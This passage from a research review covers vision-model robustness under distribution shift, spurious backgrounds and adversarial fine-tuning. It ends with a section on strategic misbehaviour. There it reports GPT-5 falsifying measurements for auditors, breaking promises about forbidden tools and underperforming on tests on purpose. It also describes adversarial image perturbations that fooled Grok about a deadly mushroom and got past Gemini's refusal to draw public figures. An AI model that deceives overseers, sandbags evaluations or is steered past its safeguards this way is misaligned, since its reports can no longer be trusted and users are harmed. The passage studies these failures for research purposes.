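If web data already contain the usual test shifts, a better test needs images unlike those common on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *LAION-C*, by applying six artificial distortions to ImageNet photos, each at five strengths. They grouped the photos into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, and tested 58 models. Many of these models had been pretrained on web images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the results cover web-trained vision models generally, not only zero-shot CLIP.

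Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than the older ImageNet-C. They easily found images in LAION with noise, blur and compression like ImageNet-C's. Models also scored much lower on LAION-C, but this is weak evidence because they chose the distortion strengths so that the hardest images would reduce either people or a ViT-B to guessing. The most direct evidence is a statistical distance between sets of image embeddings, which was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This shows a greater average difference, but LAION may still contain images similar to LAION-C's, since photo mosaics and "glitch art" both exist on the web.

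To check that the distorted images were still recognisable, they fine-tuned a large CLIP-pretrained ViT on photos with the same six distortions.

| Distortion | What it does | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds the photo from small pictures of similar colour | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it as bent line segments | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the image and its colour channels | 69.8 | 96.8 |
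| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | Covers it with patches of other images | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The large gains show that the distorted images contained enough information to classify far more of them correctly. The gains also fit the evidence from sketches, since examples of the distortion greatly improved even a model pretrained on about two billion image-text pairs.

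Li and colleagues then tested 19 people in a total of 11,400 laboratory trials. Each person had 2.5 seconds to look at an image and 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. The best model did far better than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard. On the other three distortions they were about equal, though people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. These comparisons use the best model for each condition, so they do not show that any single model matches people on all of them.

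People and models often made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which corrects the rate of agreement for chance. If two observers are both right or both wrong on a share $c$ of the images, and chance alone would give a share $c_0$, then

$$\kappa=\frac{c-c_0}{1-c_0}.$$

Suppose a person and a model are each right on 80% of images. By chance, they would agree on 68% of them ($0.8^2+0.2^2$). If they agree on 80%, $\kappa$ is 0.375, and the person also gets half of the model's errors wrong. In the experiment, $\kappa$ between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues suggest that the models use cues that people do not, probably including the background.

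High accuracy on such unusual images is the best evidence here that web-trained models can generalise beyond what they have seen. It doesn't settle whether they are generally more robust than people, because the time limit may have lowered people's scores. In another experiment, which used coloured geometric masks, six participants with no time limit scored above 93% even under the strongest mask, and better than all five models tested.

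### Larger models and more data

That experiment comes from *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which compares 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The "attacks" in the paper are colour changes, masks, added objects, ImageNet-C corruptions and ImageNet-R renditions. None of these are computed from a model's gradients, so the results are better evidence about distribution shift than about PGD attacks.

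The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. When Zimmerli and colleagues considered each factor separately, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-percentage-point lower rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4-point lower rate. But larger models usually train on more data (the correlation in this sample was 0.59). When they fit both factors together, the reduction associated with a tenfold increase was 12.5 points for model size and only 0.5 for data.

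The joint fit reduces the confounding between size and data, but the models also differ in design, training method and data quality. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million curated images without captions, had the lowest rate at 10.3%. The best SigLIP models came close but were trained on about 155 times as many images. Most CLIP models did worse than expected for the amount of data they were trained on, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to noisy web data. Another possible reason is that they tested CLIP zero-shot, while DINOv2 needs a classifier trained on labelled images. For a given CLIP design, models trained on more data almost always did better.

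The apparent conflict with the earlier finding that model size does not make CLIP more robust comes largely from how robustness is measured. The success rate, like the ratio of the two accuracies, improves as a model moves up the accuracy line, even if its effective robustness stays at zero. Larger models may simply be more accurate, which still benefits users.

### What each explanation still has in its favour

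Dataset size helps mainly by raising accuracy on both standard and shifted test sets. For robustness to drawings, their share of the training data seems to matter more than their number. A random tenth of a web dataset has a tenth as many drawings but the same share of them, and models trained on it stay on the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift. LAION's share of clear renditions is about 20 times ImageNet's.

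Captions help indirectly, by letting developers train on images that nobody has labelled, including the kinds of drawings that ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out. At test time, text also lets CLIP use classes that an ImageNet classifier lacks, though rewording the prompts for the same classes does not make it more robust. The contrastive loss is the least supported explanation for CLIP's robustness, since training with it on ImageNet photos added almost none.

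CLIP's training images explain more of its robustness than any other factor. For renditions, the explanation is now fairly specific, because removing them from training removes most of the benefit. The explanation for unusual photos is still vague. CLIP models trained only on photos kept their advantage on them, and LAION models kept their largest average advantage on ObjectNet after Shi and colleagues' adjustment. CLIP may have learned to recognise objects from new angles, or the web may contain enough unusual photos of everyday objects. Sorting LAION's photos by viewpoint and background, removing the unusual ones and retraining would help distinguish these two explanations.

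## Whether one kind of robustness brings another

Researchers have tested several inferences from one kind of robustness to another, and most of them fail. CLIP recognises sketches well mostly because its training data contains drawings, so this success gives little reason to expect that it will also cope with blur, unusual backgrounds or attacks.

### From natural shifts to corruptions and attacks

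*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compares zero-shot CLIP with ordinary ImageNet classifiers of the same architectures on seven sets of unmodified images, three sets of synthetically altered images and 11 attacks. The table shows accuracy in percent for two architectures. The query attack (NES) estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and the transfer attack (BIM) takes repeated gradient steps on a ResNet-152. Both have a perturbation budget of 8/255.

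| Test | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| Seven natural shifts, average | 38.1 | 47.5 | 58.8 | 62.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 39.2 | 26.7 | 60.1 | 43.9 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 20.2 | 12.7 | 36.4 | 25.8 |
| Query attack | 57.9 | 30.5 | 75.5 | 42.8 |
| Transfer attack | 56.2 | 54.3 | 80.2 | 64.6 |
| Wrong class name written on the photo | 68.7 | 22.6 | 80.1 | 45.6 |

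CLIP led on average under natural shift and trailed on everything else. Its lead under natural shift was less consistent for the ViT than for the ResNet. The CLIP ResNet-50 beat its counterpart on six of the seven sets, but the CLIP ViT-B/16 won on only three: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The ImageNet ViT is a strong baseline, and its score of 84.2% suggests that it was first pretrained on a larger dataset.

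CLIP scores lower than ImageNet classifiers on computed changes such as blur, but it also starts 16 to 17 points lower on ordinary photos, so the low scores do not show that it is unusually sensitive to these changes. Wang, Jia and colleagues found that its effective robustness to them is comparable to that of the ImageNet classifiers, which means the advantage CLIP has on other tests disappears here. An ImageNet classifier would still do better at sorting blurred photos into ImageNet's classes.

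A third synthetic test, ImageNet-P, gradually alters a photo, for example by tilting or brightening it, and counts how often the model's label changes. On a scale where AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 scored 33 and the CLIP version 65. The small differences between CLIP's image-text similarities may contribute to this instability, although less accurate models also tend to change labels more often.

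The attack results are harder to compare. Iterative white-box attacks reduced nearly every model to about 0% accuracy, so they don't show which models are more robust. The query attack separated the models better, with the CLIP ResNet-50 losing about half its accuracy and the ImageNet ResNet-50 only about a quarter. The transfer attack reversed this result for the ResNets, and CLIP lost a smaller share of its accuracy. The perturbations for that attack were made on a ResNet-152, which probably shares more features with other ImageNet classifiers than with CLIP, so the attack probably favored CLIP. None of these results suggests that CLIP's robustness to natural shift protects it from an attacker who can query it or use its weights.

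Written words produced the clearest difference between CLIP and ImageNet classifiers. Wang, Jia and colleagues wrote the name of a randomly chosen wrong class in eight places on each ImageNet photo. The CLIP ViT-B/16 predicted the written class for 25.1% of photos and the CLIP ResNet-50 for 40.4%, while the ImageNet classifiers predicted it for at most 0.03%. Unlike CLIP's web captions, ImageNet's labels barely train a classifier to respond to writing. The web data that helps CLIP recognize drawings therefore also creates a vulnerability that ImageNet classifiers barely have.

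Conversely, Taori and colleagues had already found that robustness to synthetic changes does not imply robustness to natural shifts.

### From standard shift tests to misleading backgrounds

A spurious feature is a cue that correlates with a label in the training data without defining it, such as snow in photos of polar bears. CLIP's good results on ImageNet's shifted test sets don't show that it relies on such cues less than other models do. Researchers designed most of those sets around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers, and CLIP could have learned different spurious features from the web.

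*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test set for finding such features. For each animal, the researchers downloaded 300 to 800 recent photos from iNaturalist, a wildlife observation website, then removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M on the photos and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, photos with the highest-accuracy background formed the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photos and 5,926 hard ones. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

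The hard backgrounds tend to be rarer on the web. Among the 100 closest matches for "ice bear" in LAION-5B, a larger web dataset, 17 usable photos showed snow and one showed grass.

Images chosen because they mislead one CLIP model could make other kinds of model look better. This can be checked because Wang, Lin and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ImageNet ResNet-50 in place of CLIP and called the result CounterAnimal-I. Each cell below gives accuracy on the easy group, accuracy on the hard group and the drop between them.

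| Model | CounterAnimal (chosen with CLIP) | CounterAnimal-I (chosen with ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 67.1 / 37.0 / 30.2 | 57.3 / 37.6 / 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1 / 56.6 / 16.5 | 73.5 / 56.6 / 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4 / 70.3 / 15.1 | 81.7 / 67.6 / 14.1 |
| ImageNet VGG-11 | 73.4 / 56.1 / 17.3 | 73.8 / 46.7 / 27.2 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 81.4 / 66.1 / 15.4 | 80.7 / 53.0 / 27.7 |
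| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 85.0 / 75.0 / 10.0 | 85.1 / 66.6 / 18.4 |

Changing the model that chose the photos changed which group looked more robust. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 and VGG-11, an older CNN, are especially useful to compare because they have almost the same accuracy on the easy photos. They also did about equally well on the hard photos in the set chosen with CLIP, but CLIP was 10 points better on those in the set chosen with a ResNet.

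OpenAI's two CLIP models lost about as much accuracy on the photos chosen with a LAION-trained CLIP as on those chosen with an ImageNet model, so the first set did not expose a weakness specific to OpenAI's models. The ImageNet models lost 8 to 12 points more on the set chosen with an ImageNet model than on the other. CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP models are sensitive to backgrounds, since every CLIP model of reasonable accuracy did worse on the hard group. The study's broader claim that ImageNet models are more robust to spurious features is poorly supported, because it holds only for features chosen using a CLIP model.

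The selection also depended partly on the wording of the text. With OpenAI's 80 templates instead of the single template, the model used for selection dropped by 23.5 points rather than 30.2.

Another objection is that the hard photos often differ from the easy ones in more than how common their backgrounds are. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, a 2024 study, notes that animals in the rare group are often camouflaged and hard even for people to find.

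Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to separate these causes. Their method groups an image's patches into clusters, blocks attention to each cluster in turn, and measures how much the image's similarity to the predicted class falls. If the clusters that matter most lie mainly outside the animal, they count the error as driven by the background. A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background drove only 6.2% of the errors on easy photos and 7.3% on hard ones. By that count, background-driven errors account for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Most errors on CounterAnimal were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

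That count may be too low, because an error can depend on both the animal and its surroundings. If a model labels a polar bear on grass as a brown bear, the bear's shape may be the main cause, but the model might have been right without the grass. The method would record only a confusion between similar animals. Agarwal and colleagues also changed backgrounds directly, using an image generator to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each. Accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with almost no drop for some classes and more than 50 points for others. This suggests that background strongly affects accuracy, although the generator may also have altered the objects.

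Older tests with controlled backgrounds also show that backgrounds affect CLIP. The Waterbirds dataset contains images of birds against matching and mismatched backgrounds. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds against water backgrounds and 70.1% against land backgrounds.

Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, report that on Waterbirds and a similar set of car photos, background patches match the class text better than the object does. Their procedure partly guarantees this, because on such datasets it labels whichever region matches the text less well as the object. Their masking results are more informative, and show that removing the background does not always help. Blanking out the supposed background and discarding half the patches raised worst-group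 accuracy by a relative 26% on Waterbirds and 82% on the car photos. The same treatment lowered it by a relative 70% on ImageNet-9, which pairs objects with random backgrounds.

CLIP's loss does not seem to discourage spurious features. Wang, Lin and colleagues prove for a simplified linear model that contrastive training learns to use a background that is prominent and strongly correlated with the caption. They also trained networks on digits whose colours usually matched their class, then tested them on two digits with random colours. Contrastive and ordinary training both reached 71.6% accuracy, and both reached 50.1% when the colours of the two digits were swapped.

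Yet CLIP may still rely less than ImageNet classifiers on the cues that models learn from ImageNet. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP resisted a collection of spurious cues, many already known from ImageNet, better than linear classifiers, but did much worse with ambiguous class names and writing in images. This fits the results on CounterAnimal-I. Each model is most vulnerable to accidental patterns in its own training data, so a fair comparison needs test images selected without using either group of models.

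### Fruit in unusual colours

Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, tested how much CLIP depends on colour. They combined the names of 37 fruits and vegetables from a public dataset with nine colours and searched the web for all 333 phrases, such as "purple lemon". They removed irrelevant results and tested a small CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder on the remaining images. Its accuracy fell from 81.02% on the dataset's ordinary test photos to 51.25% on the new images. The model often chose a class that matched the colour, such as lemon for a yellow eggplant.

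The ordinary test set has only 370 photos, but this adds an uncertainty of about 4 points, far too little to explain a 30-point drop. A bigger problem is that the new images differ in more than colour. They come from a different source and include drawings and artificially coloured fruit. They also include ordinary combinations such as green apples, which would make the effect of unusual colours look smaller. Comparing ordinary and unusual colours within the new images would separate the effect of colour from these other differences. Gare and colleagues tested only this encoder and no ImageNet classifier, so the result shows a weakness in a small CLIP model but not how it compares with other models.

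Still, the result limits what one can infer from sketches. Most sketches have no colour, and CLIP's ResNet-50 classifies them much better than an ImageNet ResNet-50 does (35.5% compared with 22.2%). Robustness to missing colour is evidently different from robustness to misleading colour. The training data could explain both results, since the web has many black-and-white drawings of lemons but few purple lemons.

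Changing the prompts helped only a little. Adding visual descriptions chosen from images raised accuracy to 85.63% on the ordinary photos and 55.09% on the new images, but the drop between the two was as large as before.

### From zero-shot to fine-tuned models

Developers often fine-tune CLIP on labelled images like those they expect in use. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) examined how this affects robustness. The table shows the accuracy of OpenAI's largest CLIP model before and after fitting a linear classifier to its embeddings of ImageNet images.

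| Test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned classifier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 75.9 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 | −4.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 57.4 | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | 70.0 | 66.2 | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 | −1.9 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.3 | 71.8 | −1.5 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 85.4%. Accuracy also rose on ImageNetV2, whose photos were collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, but fell on the other four sets. Average accuracy under shift fell by 1.5 points. Effective robustness fell by more than that, because the line for ordinary ImageNet models predicts higher accuracy under shift when ImageNet accuracy rises.

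The encoder did not change in this experiment, so its embeddings contained the same information, but the classifier used them differently. The text embeddings that serve as CLIP's zero-shot classifier come from training on many kinds of image, while a classifier fitted to ImageNet can use any direction in the embedding space that separates ImageNet's photos, including one that reflects a typical background. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared accuracy on images with strong and weak spurious cues and likewise found that fitting a linear classifier to CLIP significantly lowered effective robustness.

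Fine-tuning the whole network can reduce robustness more. Wortsman and colleagues found that larger learning rates often raised accuracy on the target data while sharply lowering it under shift. Small changes in the settings also greatly affected robustness, and accuracy on the target data did not show which settings were best for it. A developer who tunes the settings on ordinary test photos could therefore choose a much less robust model without noticing.

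Their remedy, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning. If $\theta_0$ is the list of zero-shot weights and $\theta_1$ the list of fine-tuned weights, the combined model uses

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the zero-shot model and an $\alpha$ of 1 gives the fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.2 to 0.6, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 sets it to 0.4. The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than either original.

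When only the final classifier has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. With $g(x)$ for the image embedding and $W_0$ and $W_1$ for the two classifiers,

$$g(x)^\top\big[(1-\alpha)W_0+\alpha W_1\big]=(1-\alpha)\,g(x)^\top W_0+\alpha\, g(x)^\top W_1 .$$

Averaging the scores of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models helps if they make different mistakes and are less confident when they are wrong. In an invented example, the zero-shot model scores "dog" 4 points higher than "wolf" for a sketch of a dog, while the fine-tuned model scores "wolf" 1 point higher. On average, "dog" is 1.5 points ahead. For a photo of a wolf, the fine-tuned model scores "wolf" 5 points higher and the zero-shot model scores "dog" 1 point higher, so "wolf" is 2 points ahead on average. The combined model gets both images right, although each original model gets one wrong.

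No such identity holds when fine-tuning changes the whole network, because the layers are nonlinear. Averaging all the weights of two unrelated networks usually gives a network that does no better than chance. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and usually ends close enough to them that accuracy stays high for any weighted average of the two. Wortsman and colleagues confirmed this by experiment but left the reason as an open problem.

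On the five shifted sets, WiSE-FT improved average accuracy by 4 to 6 points over earlier fine-tuning methods and by 1 to 9 points over the zero-shot models. It also improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points over standard fine-tuning. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, it beat standard fine-tuning on six other shifts, by 3.5 points on satellite photos, 6.2 on wildlife photos, and between 1.7 and 23.2 on two CIFAR-10 replications and two sets of video frames. Accuracy on the original data fell by at most 0.3 points. The advice to use 0.5 when nothing else is known is therefore based on quite varied evidence.

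*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), however, fine-tuned on photos with parts masked or replaced, and found that a middle value of $\alpha$ was no longer close to the best for averaging the original and fine-tuned weights. The paper suggests that these fine-tuned weights may be too far from the original ones for the average to work well.

Recent follow-ups extend WiSE-FT but do not retest its robustness. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied the same averaging to language models, where it kept answers varied without reducing first-attempt accuracy. In the 2026 experiments by Gare and colleagues, WiSE-FT raised a small CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 55.3% to 62.8% with 16 labelled photos per class. It took less than a minute and almost matched a prompt-tuning method that took 14 hours. With only one photo per class,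 WiSE-FT reached 58.3%, while their own method reached 60.1%. These results show that WiSE-FT is still competitive for fine-tuning with few images, but the comparison measured only ordinary accuracy, so the evidence for its robustness still comes mainly from the original experiments.

### From adversarial to natural robustness

Adversarial training makes an encoder less sensitive to small pixel changes, which might also make it rely on more stable features and so handle unusual photos better. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested this in an audit of 22 models published in April 2026. The models included ordinary CLIP, SigLIP 2 and six CLIP encoders trained with FARE or TeCoA, the two methods of adversarial fine-tuning described earlier. The audit covered classification, outlining objects and answering questions, using three kinds of difficult image:

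- Photos with misleading words, including 1,000 real photos of objects with a wrong label physically attached (RTA-100).
- ImageNet-A, the photos that a ResNet-50 misclassifies.
- Generated pictures of animals in odd situations. A search evolved the prompts, such as one for green dogs in clothes stretching in fog, to make a classifier fail as often as possible.

The adversarially trained encoders did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of these tests, although their ImageNet accuracy was comparable. They correctly classified 34.2% of ImageNet-A images and 31.6% of the photos with attached labels, both lower than CLIP's results. Although it was not adversarially trained, SigLIP 2 did best in nearly all the tests, which suggests that its pretraining mattered more than resistance to small perturbations.

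The result for written labels is consistent with FARE's objective, which preserves CLIP's original embeddings of clean photos, including any shift towards "iPod" that the word on an apple causes. The objective therefore gives no reason to expect better resistance to written words, even though FARE encoders made LLaVA worse at reading text in photos. Any detail that the encoder loses in training could also make the object itself harder to recognise.

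The audit has weaknesses. It averages over groups of encoders that differ in size and design, and it mostly attaches new components to frozen encoders instead of testing complete systems. Two of its three kinds of image come from a search for a model's errors, so the scores depend partly on which model the search used. The generated animal images are also doubtful examples of natural variation, because an optimiser chose their descriptions.

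In an independent comparison of 89 models, *Spuriosity Rankings* found that adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest effective robustness to spurious cues. These ResNets were ordinary classifiers, so the problem is not limited to CLIP or to the FARE and TeCoA objectives.

The loss may still be limited to certain kinds of adversarial training. The audit did not include encoders trained adversarially on web-scale data from the start. Malik and colleagues used such encoders to recover almost all of LLaVA's ordinary captioning performance. Testing these encoders on the audit's real photos would show whether the loss comes from resistance to attacks or from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset.

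### Which inferences hold

The table includes two inferences that do hold, both of them between closely related tests or models.

| Inference | Verdict | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts to computed corruptions | Fails | CLIP led on natural shifts but had no extra effective robustness to corruptions (Wang, Jia and colleagues) | CLIP started from lower ordinary accuracy |
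| Natural shifts to attacks | Fails | CLIP lost more accuracy under query attacks and with written words (Wang, Jia and colleagues) | CLIP did relatively well against one transfer attack |
| Standard shift tests to unusual backgrounds | Not established | The more robust group changed with the model that chose the photos (Wang, Lin and colleagues) | Hard photos differ in more than background |
| One CLIP model's difficult backgrounds to other CLIP models | Mostly holds | Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard photos (Wang, Lin and colleagues) | Some of these photos are hard for any model |
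| Sketches to unusual colours | Fails for one small CLIP model | Accuracy fell from 81.02% to 51.25% (Gare and colleagues) | Style and source changed along with colour |
| Zero-shot robustness to fine-tuned robustness | Fails with standard fine-tuning | ImageNet accuracy rose while accuracy on four of five shifted sets fell; weight averaging recovered much of the loss (Wortsman and colleagues) | The best mixture depends on the fine-tuning method |
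| Higher ImageNet accuracy to higher accuracy on very similar photos | Holds | Fine-tuning also raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 (Wortsman and colleagues) | The gain was smaller than on ImageNet |
| Adversarial robustness to natural robustness | Fails for the fine-tuned encoders tested | FARE and TeCoA encoders did worse than CLIP in most tests (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues) | Adversarial pretraining on web data remains untested here |

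## How perceptual failure differs from strategic misbehaviour

A vision-language model can give a wrong answer about a picture because it misperceived the picture or because the wrong answer serves some aim. Zhang and colleagues perturbed a photo of a death cap, a deadly mushroom, so that its embedding moved towards that of an edible oyster mushroom. When a user asked Grok to confirm a post that recommended foraging for the mushroom in the photo, Grok agreed. A model that recognised the death cap and recommended it anyway, perhaps to please the user, could have given the same reply. A more robust encoder would help with the misperception, but not with a model that had recognised the mushroom.

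### What makes misbehaviour strategic

Strategic misbehaviour is unwanted behaviour that a model selects to serve an aim of its own. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts behaviour as strategic deception only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and chose its output for this reason. The paper uses "behavioural deception" for misleading output that is only a side effect of training, such as an invented citation.

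*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines deception by its effects rather than by intentions. A signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that differs from the sender's, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. By this definition, Grok did not deceive the user about the mushroom, because the user's belief matched the model's own representation of it.

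They also list three observable signs that an error has become a strategy. The error becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, recurs reliably in similar situations, and changes what the receiver believes and does. An adversarial perturbation can produce the last two signs, since it may work every time and users may act on the result, but the error benefits the attacker rather than the model.

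Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives examples of strategic misbehaviour by GPT-5, a 2025 model. It sometimes submitted falsified measurements to auditors, broke promises not to use forbidden tools, and underperformed on tests to avoid losing capabilities. Goals in the system prompt strongly influenced this behaviour. "An aim of its own" can therefore mean one that came from the prompt, which the model then pursued in ways nobody had asked for.

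### Four questions

| Question | Adversarial perturbation | Distribution shift | Strategic misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the perception or the aim wrong? | Perception | Usually perception | Aim |
| Who is optimising for the error? | An attacker | Nobody | The model |
| Does a clean image restore good behaviour? | Yes, if the model handled the original correctly | A more familiar image usually does | Not by itself |
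| Does the behaviour depend on being observed? | No | No | Often |

Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, proposes a measure of how much a system's behaviour depends on being evaluated. Let $A$ be the system's actual goal, $B$ its behaviour, and $O$ whether someone is evaluating it. The conditional mutual information $I(B;O\mid A)$ is the number of bits that $O$ provides about $B$ once the goal is known. It is near zero for a system that openly pursues a mistaken goal. Young's example is a gardening system with the wrong idea of beauty, which plants tulips in hexagons whether or not the owner is there. The measure is higher for a system that plants native flowers before each visit and lets plain grass take over afterwards.

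With image models, distribution shift can produce the same signal. Suppose a classifier is right on 76% of test photos and 46% of photos in the field, and half of all its photos come from tests. Knowing where a photo came from then gives about 0.07 bits of information about whether the answer is right, even though the classifier has no concept of a test. The evaluator therefore has to hold the image $X$ fixed too, and measure

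$$I(B;O\mid A,X).$$

This is zero for an ordinary classifier, which gives the same answer to the same photo wherever it is.

Young compares a mismatch between the intended goal and the system's goal with one between the system's goal and its visible behaviour. Perceptual failure occurs earlier, when the encoder misrepresents the image, so a system can have the right goal, act on it openly and still be wrong.

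### The argument that alignment stays intact

Zhang and colleagues argue that their attacks on commercial models do not make the models misaligned, and that refusal training is irrelevant as a defence. The argument can be laid out in five steps:

1. The perturbation changes what the model perceives, but not its policy or its instructions.
2. Given what the model perceives, its answer is honest, helpful and within policy.
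3. A model that answers this way is aligned, even if the answer is false of the real picture.
4. Refusal training changes how a model responds to what it perceives, not what it perceives.
5. Refusal training therefore cannot stop the attack, and the relevant defence is a more robust visual representation.

A "perception oracle" is a hypothetical attacker who can show people one picture and the model another, used to work out what adversarial images can achieve. Even this attacker could not find a picture that would make a model with access to current news honestly answer "who died today?" with the name of a living billionaire. But an attacker who also controls the question can show readers a headline about an unnamed billionaire's death, show the model a photo of a living billionaire, and ask "who is it?". The model correctly names the person in the photo, and readers wrongly conclude that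 this person has died.

Longer answers support the claim that the models honestly describe what they perceive. Zhang and colleagues perturbed a photo of Tylenol, a common painkiller, towards the acne drug Roaccutane, which can cause birth defects. Grok warned against taking the drug in pregnancy, which is correct advice for Roaccutane, and then named Roaccutane.

The claim that a model is honest is weaker when the model can detect tampering, as three of the models could when asked about an altered portrait. An honest adviser who noticed signs of tampering would mention them before giving a confident answer. In Shi and colleagues' terms, leaving them out would be an omission, probably a behavioural one. Developers could train a model to report these signs without changing its encoder, although attackers might then learn to hide the signs.

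A perturbation can also change what only part of a system perceives. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview normally refuses to draw public figures, but it accepted 86% of such requests after Zhang and colleagues perturbed the photos towards computer-generated faces. Most of the resulting pictures still showed the public figure, so some part of the system had kept the original content. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the safety check depends on the embedding, while the image generator works from the visible picture. The system could therefore break its policy without any part of it having a harmful goal.

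### What refusals can still prevent

The fourth step of the argument is sound, but it does not show that refusal training is irrelevant. A refusal policy can keep a misperception from causing harm without correcting it. In one test, Zhang and colleagues altered a screenshot of a news article about an arrest so that its embedding resembled that of an unrelated public figure. Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus named that public figure in all five attempts. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to identify anyone, so the attack failed whether or not it had fooled their encoders.

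This protection was unreliable. When shown the article whose headline named its real subject, both models named the wrong public figure every time. The printed name may have made the question seem to be about the article rather than a face, but the test does not show why the models' behaviour changed.

Refusal training can limit what a model asserts from a picture alone. For example, a developer could train a model to ask for a medicine's printed name before judging its safety. Zhang and colleagues suggest encouraging models to explain their reasoning, which makes a misperception easier for users to notice. They also mention cryptographic checks that tie a photo to the camera that took it.

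Production models differ widely in how easily they are fooled, which also suggests that components beyond the encoder matter. This is weaker evidence than the refusals because the models' encoders are not public. A model that is harder to fool could have a more robust encoder, or just one less similar to the CLIP models used to make the attack. The open models MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 provide a cleaner comparison because they share an encoder and still lost very different amounts of accuracy under the same pattern.

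### A capable agent with the wrong goal

In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it with the coin in other places. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, the agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, but always running right had earned the same reward.

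*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation as a case in which a model could still do the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour fits a different goal that also worked in training. Under this definition, a model is capable of a task if a little tuning makes it do the task well. The model does not need to represent a goal internally or want to pursue it.

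One of Shah and colleagues' agents shows how this differs from a loss of capability. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent navigated well but kept following the bot, even though it could observe its penalties. It did worse than an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

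The CoinRun agent may have a wrong aim, as in strategic misbehaviour, but its failure matches distribution shift in the other three respects. Nobody was optimising for the error, returning the coin to its usual place restores good behaviour, and being observed makes no difference. Even the wrong aim is uncertain, because the network may never have learned to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Testing whether the coin's position can be read from the network's activations would help show whether it perceived the coin and ignored it.

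The coin's position is similar to a spurious feature, such as the snow behind a polar bear. A classifier that relies on snow could meet the definition of goal misgeneralisation if a little tuning made it use the bear instead. The term "goal" adds little when describing a classifier, but it helps predict what an agent will do when the route changes.

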